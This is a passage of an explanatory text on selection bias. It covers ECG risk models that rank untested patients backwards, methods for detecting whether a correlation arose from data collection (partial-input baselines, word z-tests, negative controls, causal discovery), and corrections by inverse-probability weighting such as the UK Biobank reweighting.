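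Some forms of ACS produce typical ECG patterns, but others can occur with a normal ECG. Suppose 10% of patients have a form that the ECG cannot show, so it is equally common among people with normal and abnormal ECGs. Doctors test 90% of the patients with this form because of other signs. Among the other patients, they test 10% of those with a normal ECG and 80% of those with an abnormal one. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients with each kind of ECG.

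| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, with hidden disease | 90 | 90 |
| Tested, without hidden disease | 90 | 720 |
| **Share with hidden disease, among the tested** | **50%** | **11%** |
| Untested, with hidden disease | 10 | 10 |
| Untested, without hidden disease | 810 | 180 |
| **Share with hidden disease, among the untested** | **1.2%** | **5.3%** |

Doctors need a strong reason to test someone with a normal ECG, and that reason is often a sign caused by the hidden disease. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with a higher rate of disease. Among untested patients, it is associated with a lower rate, because nearly everyone with a normal ECG and no other signs goes untested.

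Schubert and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance that a patient with the hidden disease gets tested, and b the chance for a patient with the same ECG but without the disease. By the earlier odds formula, the odds of hidden disease among the tested are the population odds times a/b. For the untested, the chances of going without a test take the place of a and b:

odds among the untested = odds in the population × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

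The population odds are 1 to 9. For a normal ECG, a/b is 9, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. For an abnormal ECG, a/b is only 1.125. The ECG and the doctors' other information both influence testing, so S is a collider. Selection distorts the frequency of disease because the data don't include that other information, just as the earlier clinic study didn't record family history.

Whether the overall ranking reverses also depends on the visible forms of the disease. Suppose 2% of patients with a normal ECG and 30% of those with an abnormal one have a visible form. Assume also that nobody has both forms and that testing leaves these percentages roughly unchanged. Among tested patients, the total risk is then about 52% with a normal ECG and 41% with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, it is about 3% and 35%. A model trained on the tested group would correctly learn that normal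 ECGs carry more risk in that group, but it would give its lowest scores to the untested patients who most need attention. The ranking reverses because, among tested patients, hidden disease is 39 points more common with a normal ECG, while visible disease is only 28 points more common with an abnormal one.

### The simulation

To find out when this happens, Schubert and colleagues simulated patients whose ECG signal x ranged from 0 to 1. Among patients without hidden disease, the share with visible disease rose with x from 5% to 35%. Hidden disease was unrelated to x. A clinical sign unavailable to the model was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Under fully targeted testing, doctors tested 90% of patients with this sign. For patients without it, the testing rate rose with x from 5% to 90%. The researchers then mixed this policy, in varying proportions,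 with testing half of all patients at random.

Instead of training a model, they calculated the exact risk among tested patients at each x and used it as the score, so any failure came from selection alone. Hidden disease made up 70% of all positive cases. As testing became more targeted, the AUC among untested patients at first rose slightly, because fewer hidden cases remained in that group. It dropped sharply once the targeted policy made up more than about 40% of the mixture, fell below 0.5 at about 60%, and reached 0.38 under fully targeted testing. A score for the visible disease alone remained informative throughout.

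The simulation's settings show why. Under fully targeted testing, the risk among tested patients falls from 75% at x = 0 to about 55% at x = 0.5 and then stays roughly level. Among untested patients, it rises from 14% at x = 0 to 30% at x = 0.5 and 56% at x = 1.

The researchers also varied the share of positive cases with hidden disease while keeping testing fully targeted. The AUC fell below 0.5 when hidden disease made up about 35% to 40% of positive cases, or roughly 10% to 12% of all simulated patients. The ranking reversed only when targeted testing and hidden disease were both present.

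### ECG models inside and outside the tested group

Schubert and colleagues ran a test on real patients using emergency department records from an American hospital. They separated 2,437 visits followed by catheterisation within 10 days from 65,854 visits followed by neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They further trained three existing ECG models (ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow) on the catheterised group to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, their stand-in for ACS.

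Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no label for a blocked artery, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major adverse cardiac events, such as heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms and death, in the following 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478 for these events and 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths alone.

The drop reflects changes in both the patients and the outcome. The substitute outcome is imperfect because a missed blockage does not always lead to an event within 30 days, and such events can have other causes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer relied on the same kind of outcome and identified two further weaknesses. Except for deaths, the records include events only if the patient returns to the same health system. Doctors may also have recognised a patient's risk but decided against testing because the patient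 was too frail for treatment.

Frailty could explain part of the reversal without any hidden heart disease. A model that predicts who receives a stent may learn to give low scores to people too ill for the procedure, and these people are more likely to die. In the data that Schubert and colleagues used, adverse events followed 12.7% of untested visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a rate of 1.1% after excluding patients in poor health and those with known heart damage. The two groups also differ in other ways, since everyone in the newer study had an ECG and many of the earlier patients did not. Schubert and colleagues applied the dataset's exclusions for some existing conditions, but the 12.7% rate suggests that many seriously ill people remained.

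The outcome captures some missed blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts when staff happened to test more patients with shifts when they tested fewer. Among high-risk patients, the additional testing reduced deaths over the following year.

### Training on a different diagnosis

Schubert and colleagues then changed the label and kept the rest of the training the same. They used about 18,000 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, all from patients who had undergone catheterisation and had a specific diagnosis. Occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack with a sudden blockage of an artery. STEMI is a heart attack with a characteristic rise in one part of the ECG, and NSTEMI is one without it. Unstable angina reduces blood flow without killing enough muscle for a blood test to detect, and the ECG can look normal. The ACS label covered STEMI, NSTEMI and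 unstable angina. They trained a model for each diagnosis and applied each one to the American patients.

| Training label | AUC for the same label, Chongqing | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterised American patients | AUC for adverse events, untested American patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
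| All ACS | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |

Among the untested patients, the rate of adverse events rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest OMI scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For unstable angina scores, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. Event rates were high at both ends of the scale for the all-ACS model, which suggests that it had learned both a real signal and a misleading one. That model would have looked best to a developer who checked only the catheterised patients.

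The contrast fits the theory, but the result for unstable angina has another possible cause. In the Chongqing training data, the 1,151 ECGs labelled STEMI, 984 labelled NSTEMI and 4,977 labelled unstable angina add up to the 7,112 labelled ACS, so no ECG had two of these diagnoses. A model for unstable angina therefore learns to count signs of a heart attack against the diagnosis. Even among patients who had catheterisation, its scores tended to rank patients in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.462 for all ACS in Chongqing and 0.402 for adverse events in the American hospital. The separate labels cannot explain the reversal in the three models trained on stents and bypass surgery, because heart attack patients receive those treatments too. Differences between the two hospitals could also affect the comparison, although the OMI, STEMI and NSTEMI models still worked on untested American patients.

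### Weighting in the simulation

In an appendix, Schubert and colleagues test whether reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones prevents the reversal. Each tested patient receives the weight (1 − e)/e, where e is the patient's chance of being tested. The researchers fitted models to 30,000 simulated patients, of whom about 18,800 were tested, and repeated the experiment ten times. The AUCs are for the untested patients, and hidden disease again makes up 70% of positive cases.

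| Training method | AUC |
|---|---|
| All disease, no weights | 0.378 |
| All disease, weights based on the ECG signal only | 0.378 |
| All disease, weights based on the ECG signal and the clinical sign | 0.638 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 |

Weights based on the ECG alone cannot correct the selection bias because all patients with the same ECG get the same weight. In the example with 1,000 normal ECGs, 90 tested patients have hidden disease and 90 do not, so multiplying both numbers by the same weight leaves the share with disease at 50%. Weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested are 0.1/0.9 for those with hidden disease and 0.9/0.1 for the others. The weighted counts are 10 and 810, the same as in the untested group.

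Training on visible disease produced the same ranking as the successful weights, but less accurate probabilities for disease overall, because it left out the hidden cases. It requires labels that separate the forms of the disease, while weighting requires knowing what influenced the doctors. In this simulation, the researchers supplied the true probabilities for the weights, but a hospital would have to estimate them.

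Schubert and colleagues recommend either choosing a label that the model's inputs can reveal or adding inputs such as symptoms and blood tests, and evaluating the model on untested patients wherever possible. They expect the same problem in breast cancer screening. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of the disease, often shows up on a mammogram as small calcium deposits. Invasive lobular carcinoma can be invisible on a mammogram, and doctors may find it through other scans or an examination. A model trained on mammograms with biopsy results would learn from both kinds of case, including women whose doctors ordered a biopsy for reasons the mammogram does not show.

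## Testing whether a correlation comes from the collection process

Schubert and colleagues could explain why their models ranked patients backwards because they knew how doctors chose whom to test. Someone who receives a finished dataset often lacks such knowledge, and in general cannot tell from the data alone whether selection created a correlation.

Suppose traits X and Y are independent in population A and each occurs in half of all cases. A case enters the dataset with probability 0.9 if it has both traits, 0.5 if it has exactly one and 0.1 if it has neither. In population B, the traits are negatively related and every case enters the dataset.

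| Traits | Share of population A | Selection probability in A | Share of A's dataset | Share of population B | Share of B's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only X | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two datasets are identical, with an odds ratio of 0.36, so any test that uses only the dataset must give the same result for both. Separating A from B requires outside information or an assumption about how the data arose. A test can also give a false alarm, by indicating that the collection process created a correlation that exists in the population, or a miss, by failing to detect that the process created a correlation.

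### Models that see part of the input

The simplest test needs only an expectation about the task. If a problem is supposed to require two pieces of information, a model that receives one of them should do no better than guessing. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which the researcher keeps only one part of each input in the training and test sets, trains a model from scratch on the reduced data, and measures its accuracy. The hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI were partial-input baselines of this kind.

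A high score shows that the visible part predicts the label in this dataset, but not why. One of Poliak's classifiers succeeded partly because of a regularity in the world, so it would be wrong to blame the annotators for that. A high score also doesn't show that a model with the full input relies on the cue. Testing that requires changing the input. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used edited examples to check whether models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that look for the error in the record of an AI agent's work. It moves a cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

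A low score from a hypothesis-only model does not rule out an artifact. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which they copied each example three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this data, but a model that sees both sentences can find the label in the premise. A premise-only model could do the same, so they also built a version on which both baselines fail. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F. With C in the premise, B means contradiction instead. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither sentence predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it.

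SNLI itself contains milder patterns of this sort. A BERT-based classifier got 88.3% of the test examples right with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples showed children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this pattern an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. The pattern could also partly reflect what photographs show, since children often do smile at cameras.

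### Counting words one at a time

A partial-input baseline gives one score for a whole dataset. Gardner and colleagues propose a test that examines single features, such as words. It compares p̂, the share of a given label among the n occurrences of a word, with p₀, the share to expect if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation in n occurrences, so z is the observed deviation in those units. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 1/2, and for SNLI it is 1/3.

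In Gardner's model of annotators who discard examples, a discard probability r of 0.2 raises the share of label 1 from 50% to 55.6%. With 100 occurrences of the word, chance deviations are typically 5 points, so z is about 1.1, which could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 occurrences, chance deviations are typically half a point, so z is about 11.

These are the values for an average dataset. The observed share varies around p = 55.6% with binomial variance p(1 − p)/n. (The paper squares p(1 − p), which makes the variance too small.) With 100 occurrences, z therefore exceeds 2.33, the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 1% level, only about one time in nine, and the test misses a real bias the rest of the time.

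Testing many words produces false positives. SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and testing each at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them even if none were linked to a label. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the cutoff for z to about 5. A word with r = 0.2 must then occur about 2,000 times before the test is more likely than not to flag it.

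Even with this strict cutoff, a very large number of words in SNLI fail the test, many of them only slightly associated with one label. The words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there". A word that occurs 100 times must have one label in about 57% of its uses to fail, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%. Earlier studies ranked words by how uneven their labels were, which favours rare words and overlooks common ones such as "to".

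The number of words the test flags depends on the dataset's size as well as its quality. When Gardner and colleagues drew a random 24% of SNLI, the test flagged far fewer words, although the same annotators had written the sentences. They also count every appearance of a word separately, so two appearances in the same sentence count as two pieces of evidence even though they share a label. This exaggerates z somewhat. The test covers only one feature at a time, so it misses combinations such as Feng's code words.

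The test shows that a word and a label are correlated in the dataset. Concluding that the collection process caused the correlation requires assuming that no single word should carry information about the label, and Eisenstein's grammar shows that this assumption is doubtful. Gardner and colleagues themselves give an example of a false alarm. They applied the test to phrases that can belong to either a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. They accept that this correlation is not an artifact, because English grammar hardly allows anything else.

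### Variables that ought to be unrelated

Sometimes a researcher knows from outside the data that two variables are independent in the population. McMilin's test sentences relied on this for gender and date of birth. A cleaner example is that, outside the sex chromosomes, the genetic variants a child inherits don't depend on its sex, so a variant should be equally common in newborn girls and boys. If it is more common among the men in a study than among the women, the study may have recruited the two sexes differently.

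Suppose 5% of people invited to a study take part, and a variant raises this to 6% among men but makes no difference among women. The selection factor is 0.06 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 1.2, so the variant has an odds ratio of 1.2 with being male in the study. *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* derives a similar relation, in which a variant's apparent effect on sex is proportional to the difference between its effects on men's and women's participation.

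If the variant raises participation to 6% in both sexes, the factor is 1 and the test misses it, although carriers are overrepresented in the study. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* describes this limitation and presents a method for finding such variants from the participants' genotypes.

The test has also produced false positives. Pirastu and colleagues argued that differences in variant frequencies between men and women in UK Biobank could reflect recruitment. According to *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits*, later work by Kasimatis and colleagues traced many of the apparent associations to a measurement error in which laboratory probes meant for other chromosomes had attached to the sex chromosomes. Differences in survival are another possible cause. *Drivers of systemic male-female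 allele frequency divergence in humans* looks for variants that affect men's and women's survival differently, but notes that a disease may also keep people out of a study without killing them, which would produce the same pattern in the data.

Researchers studying the effect of an exposure, such as a drug or a diet, often look for a *negative control outcome*, which the exposure cannot cause. Any association between the two must therefore have another source. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises stating in advance which bias the control should detect and the expected direction of that bias.

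The choice of control affects whether the test works, as *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* shows by simulation. Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure, because people do not choose their genes. Of seven candidate controls, only the three that depended on the confounder of exposure and outcome showed the same pattern of bias as the main analysis under every selection rule. They worked even when they had no connection to selection themselves. Selection makes the genetic variant correlate with the confounder, so the variant also correlates with a control that depends on the confounder.

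Controls that depended on the exposure but not on the confounder failed to detect the bias when the variant and the confounder both influenced selection. Controls that influenced selection, or shared a cause with it, falsely indicated bias when the variant also influenced selection. Selection is then a collider between the control and the variant, whether or not it biases the result for the outcome of interest.

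### Comparison with another sample

The most direct test is to take a random sample of the population. Sackett used one to compare recently hospitalised people with everyone else. The sample does not need to be large if the effect is strong. In the opening example, the correlation between X and Y is 0 in population A and −0.19 in population B. In a random sample of 200 cases, the correlation typically differs from the true value by about 0.07 by chance, so 200 cases are usually enough to tell the two populations apart.

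Checking how common each trait is takes even fewer cases, since X occurs in half of population A and 70% of population B. However, this check can show that selection took place but not that it affected the correlation. For example, the doubling rule discussed earlier makes each trait more common in the dataset but leaves the two independent.

A dataset can match the population on each trait separately and still contain a correlation that the population lacks. Suppose X and Y are independent and each occurs in half the population, and a collector keeps half of the cases with both traits or neither, but only a tenth of the cases with exactly one. Each trait still occurs in half of the dataset, but the odds ratio between them has risen from 1 to 25. Showing that a sample matches the census on age and on sex therefore does not rule out a correlation created by the collection process.

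Researchers using medical records can often find population figures for a single exposure more easily than a full random sample. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* combines such figures with several control groups to study obesity, diabetes and tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder. Doctors find these tears by imaging, which they order only for patients with symptoms. Each comparison has its own weakness, but a proposed selection mechanism has to be consistent with the results of all of them.

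Two sources can disagree for reasons other than selection. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares observational studies with randomised trials and tries to tell the reasons apart. One example is the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study in which the observational data at first suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease and stroke, but the trial found a higher risk. Many women in the observational part had started treatment before they enrolled, and those who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting it were missing from the treated group.

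Demirel and colleagues estimate the discrepancy separately for different types of patient. If an unrecorded factor confounds the comparison by influencing who receives treatment, its influence will be stronger for some types of patient than for others. The recorded information will predict treatment poorly where that influence is strong, so the discrepancy should be largest where treatment is hardest to predict. If the factor instead influences who enters the study, the discrepancy should be largest where entry is hardest to predict. Their proofs assume a single yes/no hidden factor, though they also tested the method with continuous ones. The method needs a valid trial on a comparable population and covers only the mechanisms they list.

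A second source can also fail to reveal selection bias if it has the same bias. Two hospitals may show similar correlations because both collect data from people who are ill. *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans* looks for signals that recur in several biobanks to remove effects specific to one study's recruitment, but acknowledges that some recruitment biases may be common to all of them.

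When no second sample exists, researchers can calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain the result. Griffith and colleagues provide a web tool for this and apply it to a report that smokers were less likely to have COVID-19. In the simplest version, each trait adds a fixed amount to a baseline chance of entering the dataset. If each adds as much as the baseline, two traits that are independent in the population will have an odds ratio of 0.75 in the dataset. An odds ratio of 0.36 requires each trait to add four times the baseline, as in population A. Judging whether selection that strong is believable requires knowing how people entered the dataset. The analysis shows only that selection could have produced the association, and it can understate the problem if other factors also affect entry.

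### Causal discovery that allows for selection

A correlation between only two variables doesn't reveal whether one causes the other, they share a hidden cause, or both influence selection. With more than two variables, the pattern of dependence among them carries some information about selection. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm tests which variables are independent of each other, with and without holding others fixed, and then works out what all the causal graphs compatible with the results have in common. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 1995) shows how to interpret its output when there may be both hidden variables and selection.

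In one worked example, a dataset records whether people were exposed to pollen, caught a cold virus, had an inflamed nose and bought tissues. Pollen and the virus are independent in the data, and both are linked to an inflamed nose. Among people with the same state of the nose, buying tissues is unrelated to either pollen or the virus. From these patterns, FCI infers that inflammation leads people to buy tissues, even if the data come from a selected group.

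If the correlation between inflammation and tissue-buying came from selection on both, inclusion in the dataset (S) would be an effect of inflammation. Inflammation is a collider because pollen and the virus both cause it, so selecting on one of its effects would make pollen and the virus correlated in the dataset, and they are not. If inflammation and tissue-buying had a hidden common cause, or if buying tissues caused inflammation, pollen and tissue-buying would be correlated among people with the same level of inflammation. They are not correlated there either, so the only remaining explanation is that inflammation causes people to buy tissues.

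Some patterns of independence can arise only through selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with four variables arranged in a ring. Each variable is independent of the one opposite it once the other two are fixed, and there are no other independencies. For example, suppose four strangers with unrelated opinions sit around each table, and a dataset keeps only the tables where all neighbours got on. Each person's opinion is then linked to both neighbours' opinions, but once we know those, it tells us nothing more about the opinion of the person opposite. Without selection, causal arrows or hidden causes among the four variables cannot produce this pattern, because at least one variable would be a collider, and fixing it would link the variables on either side.

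FCI relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the selected data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that cancel exactly. The doubling rule breaks this assumption, so FCI would not detect the traits' joint influence on selection. Spirtes and colleagues also assume that the same causal graph holds for selected and unselected cases. For example, a study that included only men could show no effect of a drug that affects survival only in women. Small samples can cause false alarms. If the link between two people on opposite sides of the table is real but weak, the test may fail to detect it, and the data will appear to show the pattern that requires selection.

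### Selection in sequences

Knowing the order of items in time allows more conclusions, because later items cannot cause earlier ones. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers such sequences X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. Suppose X₁ and X₃ are correlated, and X₂ influences X₃ but has no direct link to X₁. The task is to find out whether X₁ causes X₃ or the data were selected on both.

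If X₁ causes X₃, then X₃ is a collider between X₁ and X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but conditioning on X₃ makes them dependent. For instance, if X₃ occurs with probability 0.9 when both X₁ and X₂ are present, 0.5 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is, the cases with X₃ have exactly the same frequencies as the dataset from population A.

Selection produces the opposite pattern. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses, and X₃ matches X₂ 80% of the time. The collector keeps every case in which X₁ matches X₃ and a quarter of the rest. Among the kept cases, X₁ matches X₃ 80% of the time and X₂ 68% of the time, so X₁ and X₂ are dependent. Once X₃ is fixed, X₁ matches it 80% of the time whatever X₂ is, so X₁ and X₂ are independent. If X₁ causes X₃ and the data were also selected on both, X₁ and X₂ are dependent whether or not X₃ is fixed.

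This argument depends on the ordering, because without it an analyst could explain the second pattern by saying that X₃ causes both X₁ and X₂. Zheng and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning identifies every selected pair and every direct causal link in a sequence, given faithfulness, no hidden common causes and certain conditions on the graph. The result does not assume a particular form for the relations or require experiments.

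The conditions on the graph are fairly restrictive. For a selected pair, the later item must have a link to the item just before it, the earlier item must have no link to the item just after the pair, and the later item must not have several distant causes. Without the link to a predecessor, there is no collider to test. A second theorem allows hidden common causes but adds further conditions, including that no pair is both confounded and selected. These conditions describe the structure that the method is trying to discover, so a user usually cannot check them beforehand. In simulations with 8 to 20 variables and 10,000 cases, the algorithm recovered the structure well when the conditions held. When they did not, it sometimes reported, without any warning, a direct link between neighbouring items that only shared a hidden common cause.

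Zheng and colleagues also applied the algorithm to music, reasoning that a composer selects combinations of passages that fit together. They treated each bar of a guitar motif from *Hotel California* as a variable and values at different sound frequencies as the cases. In two simultaneous guitar parts, the algorithm found selection on the first and fifth bars, which they relate to the Andalusian cadence, a chord progression common in flamenco. In the string part of *Panis Angelicus*, it linked two segments that carry important lines of the hymn.

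This is weak evidence that the method works on real data. Nobody knows the true causal graph of a song, and the researchers looked for a musical meaning after seeing the output. The cases are also frequencies from a single recording, and neighbouring frequencies tend to be similar, so the independence tests probably have less information than they would with the same number of independent cases.

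### Recent methods with other assumptions

Questionnaires pose a further difficulty because they don't measure variables such as trust directly. Dai and colleagues assume that relations are linear with normally distributed noise, and that selection depends on weighted sums of the variables. Under these assumptions, hidden traits and selection both produce patterns in the covariances between answers. One hidden trait that influences four answers produces the same pattern as selection on a weighted sum of the four, but larger structures can produce different patterns. Their results for the World Values Survey suggest that trust in other people influenced who took part in Canada, China and Germany. This is plausible, since trusting people may be more willing to answer questions, but it remains a hypothesis without data on people who refused.

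A filter with a sharp cutoff is easier to see through. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, study rules that keep every case in some region and none outside it. By Bayes' rule, the density of the selected data inside the region is the population density divided by a constant:

log p(x | S=1) = log p(x) − log P(S=1)

The constant doesn't change the slope or curvature of the log density, so both are the same in the dataset as in the population, except at the edge of the region. For example, the earlier filter on the sum of two independent scores makes the scores correlated among the documents kept. But inside the region, the slope of the log density in the direction of one score still doesn't depend on the other score. In an unfiltered normal population with correlated scores, that slope would depend on the other score.

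Qiu and colleagues use this to recover causal graphs from filtered data, provided each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, except when the relations are linear and the noise is normal. The reasoning fails for rules that change the chance of entry gradually, because they alter the slope everywhere and can make selection look like a relation in the population. Estimating slopes also takes a lot of data, particularly near the edge of the region.

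Other methods compare several datasets. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth note in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) that a change in a selection rule alters the apparent behaviour of every variable that directly or indirectly influences selection, while a change in a hidden common cause alters only the variables it affects directly. Their algorithm, STRUBI, groups variables whose behaviour changes in the same datasets and reports selection if a group includes most of its members' causes.

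STRUBI has been tested on measurements of eleven proteins and lipids in human immune cells under different interventions. When only cells with high levels of the protein PKC were kept and PKC was then deleted from the data, STRUBI correctly detected selection and found six of PKC's eight causes. When PKC was deleted without filtering the cells, it correctly detected a hidden common cause. The method requires a causal graph to start from, many contexts, and changes that are rare and independent of each other. It can give a false positive if a hidden cause affects a set of variables together with all of their causes.

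Experiments can distinguish selection from other explanations for a correlation, even with only two variables. Suppose two fair coins are independent and the dataset keeps only pairs that match. If someone sets the first coin to tails before the filter acts, the second will always be tails among the pairs kept. If the coins matched because of a hidden common cause, setting one would not affect the other. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this kind and shows that some causal graphs that passive observation cannot tell apart become distinguishable once researchers can intervene.

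Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias*, test for selection by changing genes in cells. Only surviving cells enter a dataset, so two genes that both affect survival can look related. Changing either gene then shifts the distribution of the other among the survivors. If one gene regulates the other, only changes to the regulator have this effect, and if the two share a hidden common cause, neither change does. In leukaemia cells, changing either AURKA or TOR1AIP1 shifted the activity of the other, although databases record no regulation between them. Luo and colleagues conclude that selection links the two. Two genes that regulate each other would show the same pattern, but the method assumes that causal relations do not run in loops.

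## Correcting for selection and what each correction assumes

Correcting for selection, like testing for it, requires something from outside the dataset, such as the selection probabilities, an assumption about how selection works, a judgement about which correlations should not exist, or new data.

### Weighting by selection probability

*Inverse-probability weighting* makes a case count for more the less likely it was to enter the dataset. Cortes and colleagues give the weight that exactly undoes selection:

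weight of a case = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | case)

The numerator is the fraction of the whole population that enters the dataset, which is 0.5 for population A in the previous section. Dividing the dataset's shares of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05 by their selection probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.5 each time, and multiplying by the numerator gives the true shares of 0.25 each.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the researcher knows only how selection depends on X. The dataset includes 70% of the cases with X and 30% of those without it.

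| Traits | Share of dataset | Selection probability | Share after weighting | Selection rate by X alone | Share after weighting by X alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Only X | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Only Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Odds ratio | 0.36 | | 1 | | 0.36 |

Weighting by X alone corrects the share of cases with X to 50% but leaves the odds ratio at 0.36, because cases with the same value of X get the same weight whether or not they have Y. It also raises the share with Y from 70% to 74%, further from the true 50%. A second weight based on Y alone could correct that share too, but the odds ratio would still be 0.36.

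Weighting recovers the population under two conditions. The researcher must have measured every cause of selection, except those unrelated to the variables under study. Every kind of case must also have some chance of entering the dataset, which rules out weighting for datasets like the merged COVID-19 X-rays.

The selection probabilities usually have to be estimated from a second sample. Cortes and colleagues show that an unlabelled sample of the population is enough if selection depends only on the features. For example, if 200 people in that sample share a combination of features and 100 of them are also in the labelled dataset, the estimated selection probability for that combination is 0.5. An unlabelled sample cannot show whether selection also depends on the label.

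Estimated weights contain inaccuracies, which can change the trained model's error. For a family of learning methods that includes support vector regression, Cortes and colleagues show that this change is at most proportional to the total difference between the estimated and true weights. The limit is lower with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple.

Even correct weights make estimates less precise. In the example, each case with neither trait has a weight of 5, so chance variation among these few cases strongly affects the result. By a standard approximation (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), 1,000 weighted cases from this dataset give about as much precision as 530 randomly sampled ones.

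### Weighting half a million volunteers

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024), van Alten, Domingue and colleagues estimated weights by comparing about 491,000 participants with 687,000 census records of people who could have received an invitation. They predicted participation from ten characteristics that both sources recorded, including education, housing and self-reported health.

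Before weighting, some associations had the wrong sign. Participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census the older group was about 5 percentage points more likely to do so. Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations with a yes/no outcome. This figure probably overstates the reduction for other variables, because the researchers tested the weights on the same characteristics they had used to build them. When they re-estimated the weights without the two variables in an association, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias.

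Weighting reduced the effective sample size to 32% of the original number, or roughly 157,000. It also changed results for variables that the census does not cover. For example, it raised the estimated death rate of physically inactive participants from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week.

These weights make the participants resemble the people UK Biobank invited, but not the whole country, because people over 69 and those living far from the assessment centres had no chance of taking part.

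Van Alten and colleagues point out that adding the causes of participation to a regression as control variables is not a safe substitute for weighting. Suppose education and age both affect health, and healthy people volunteer more often. Health is then a collider, and comparing people in equal health makes education and age correlated, just as selecting healthy people does. Recording family history helped in the earlier clinic example because distance from the clinic did not affect family history.

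If researchers can't estimate the weights, they can calculate the results for a range of plausible ones. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* develops this approach and uses known facts about the population to narrow the range. For instance, if the odds ratio in the dataset is 0.36 and the selection factor is between 0.3 and 1, the odds ratio in the population is between 0.36 and 1.2, so the association could go in either direction.

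Selection bias is harder to correct in language models because the text does not record its cause, which in McMilin's causal graph is people's access to resources. Reweighting a finished model's predictions does not help, because the model has already learned the distorted link between gender and date. McMilin concludes that the only weight that would remove the link is zero, which means ignoring the model's guess. But the link can help identify sentences that leave the gender open, because the large RoBERTa model relied on the date only in those sentences. If changing the date changes the prediction, a system could use a gender-neutral pronoun instead.

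### Heckman's two equations

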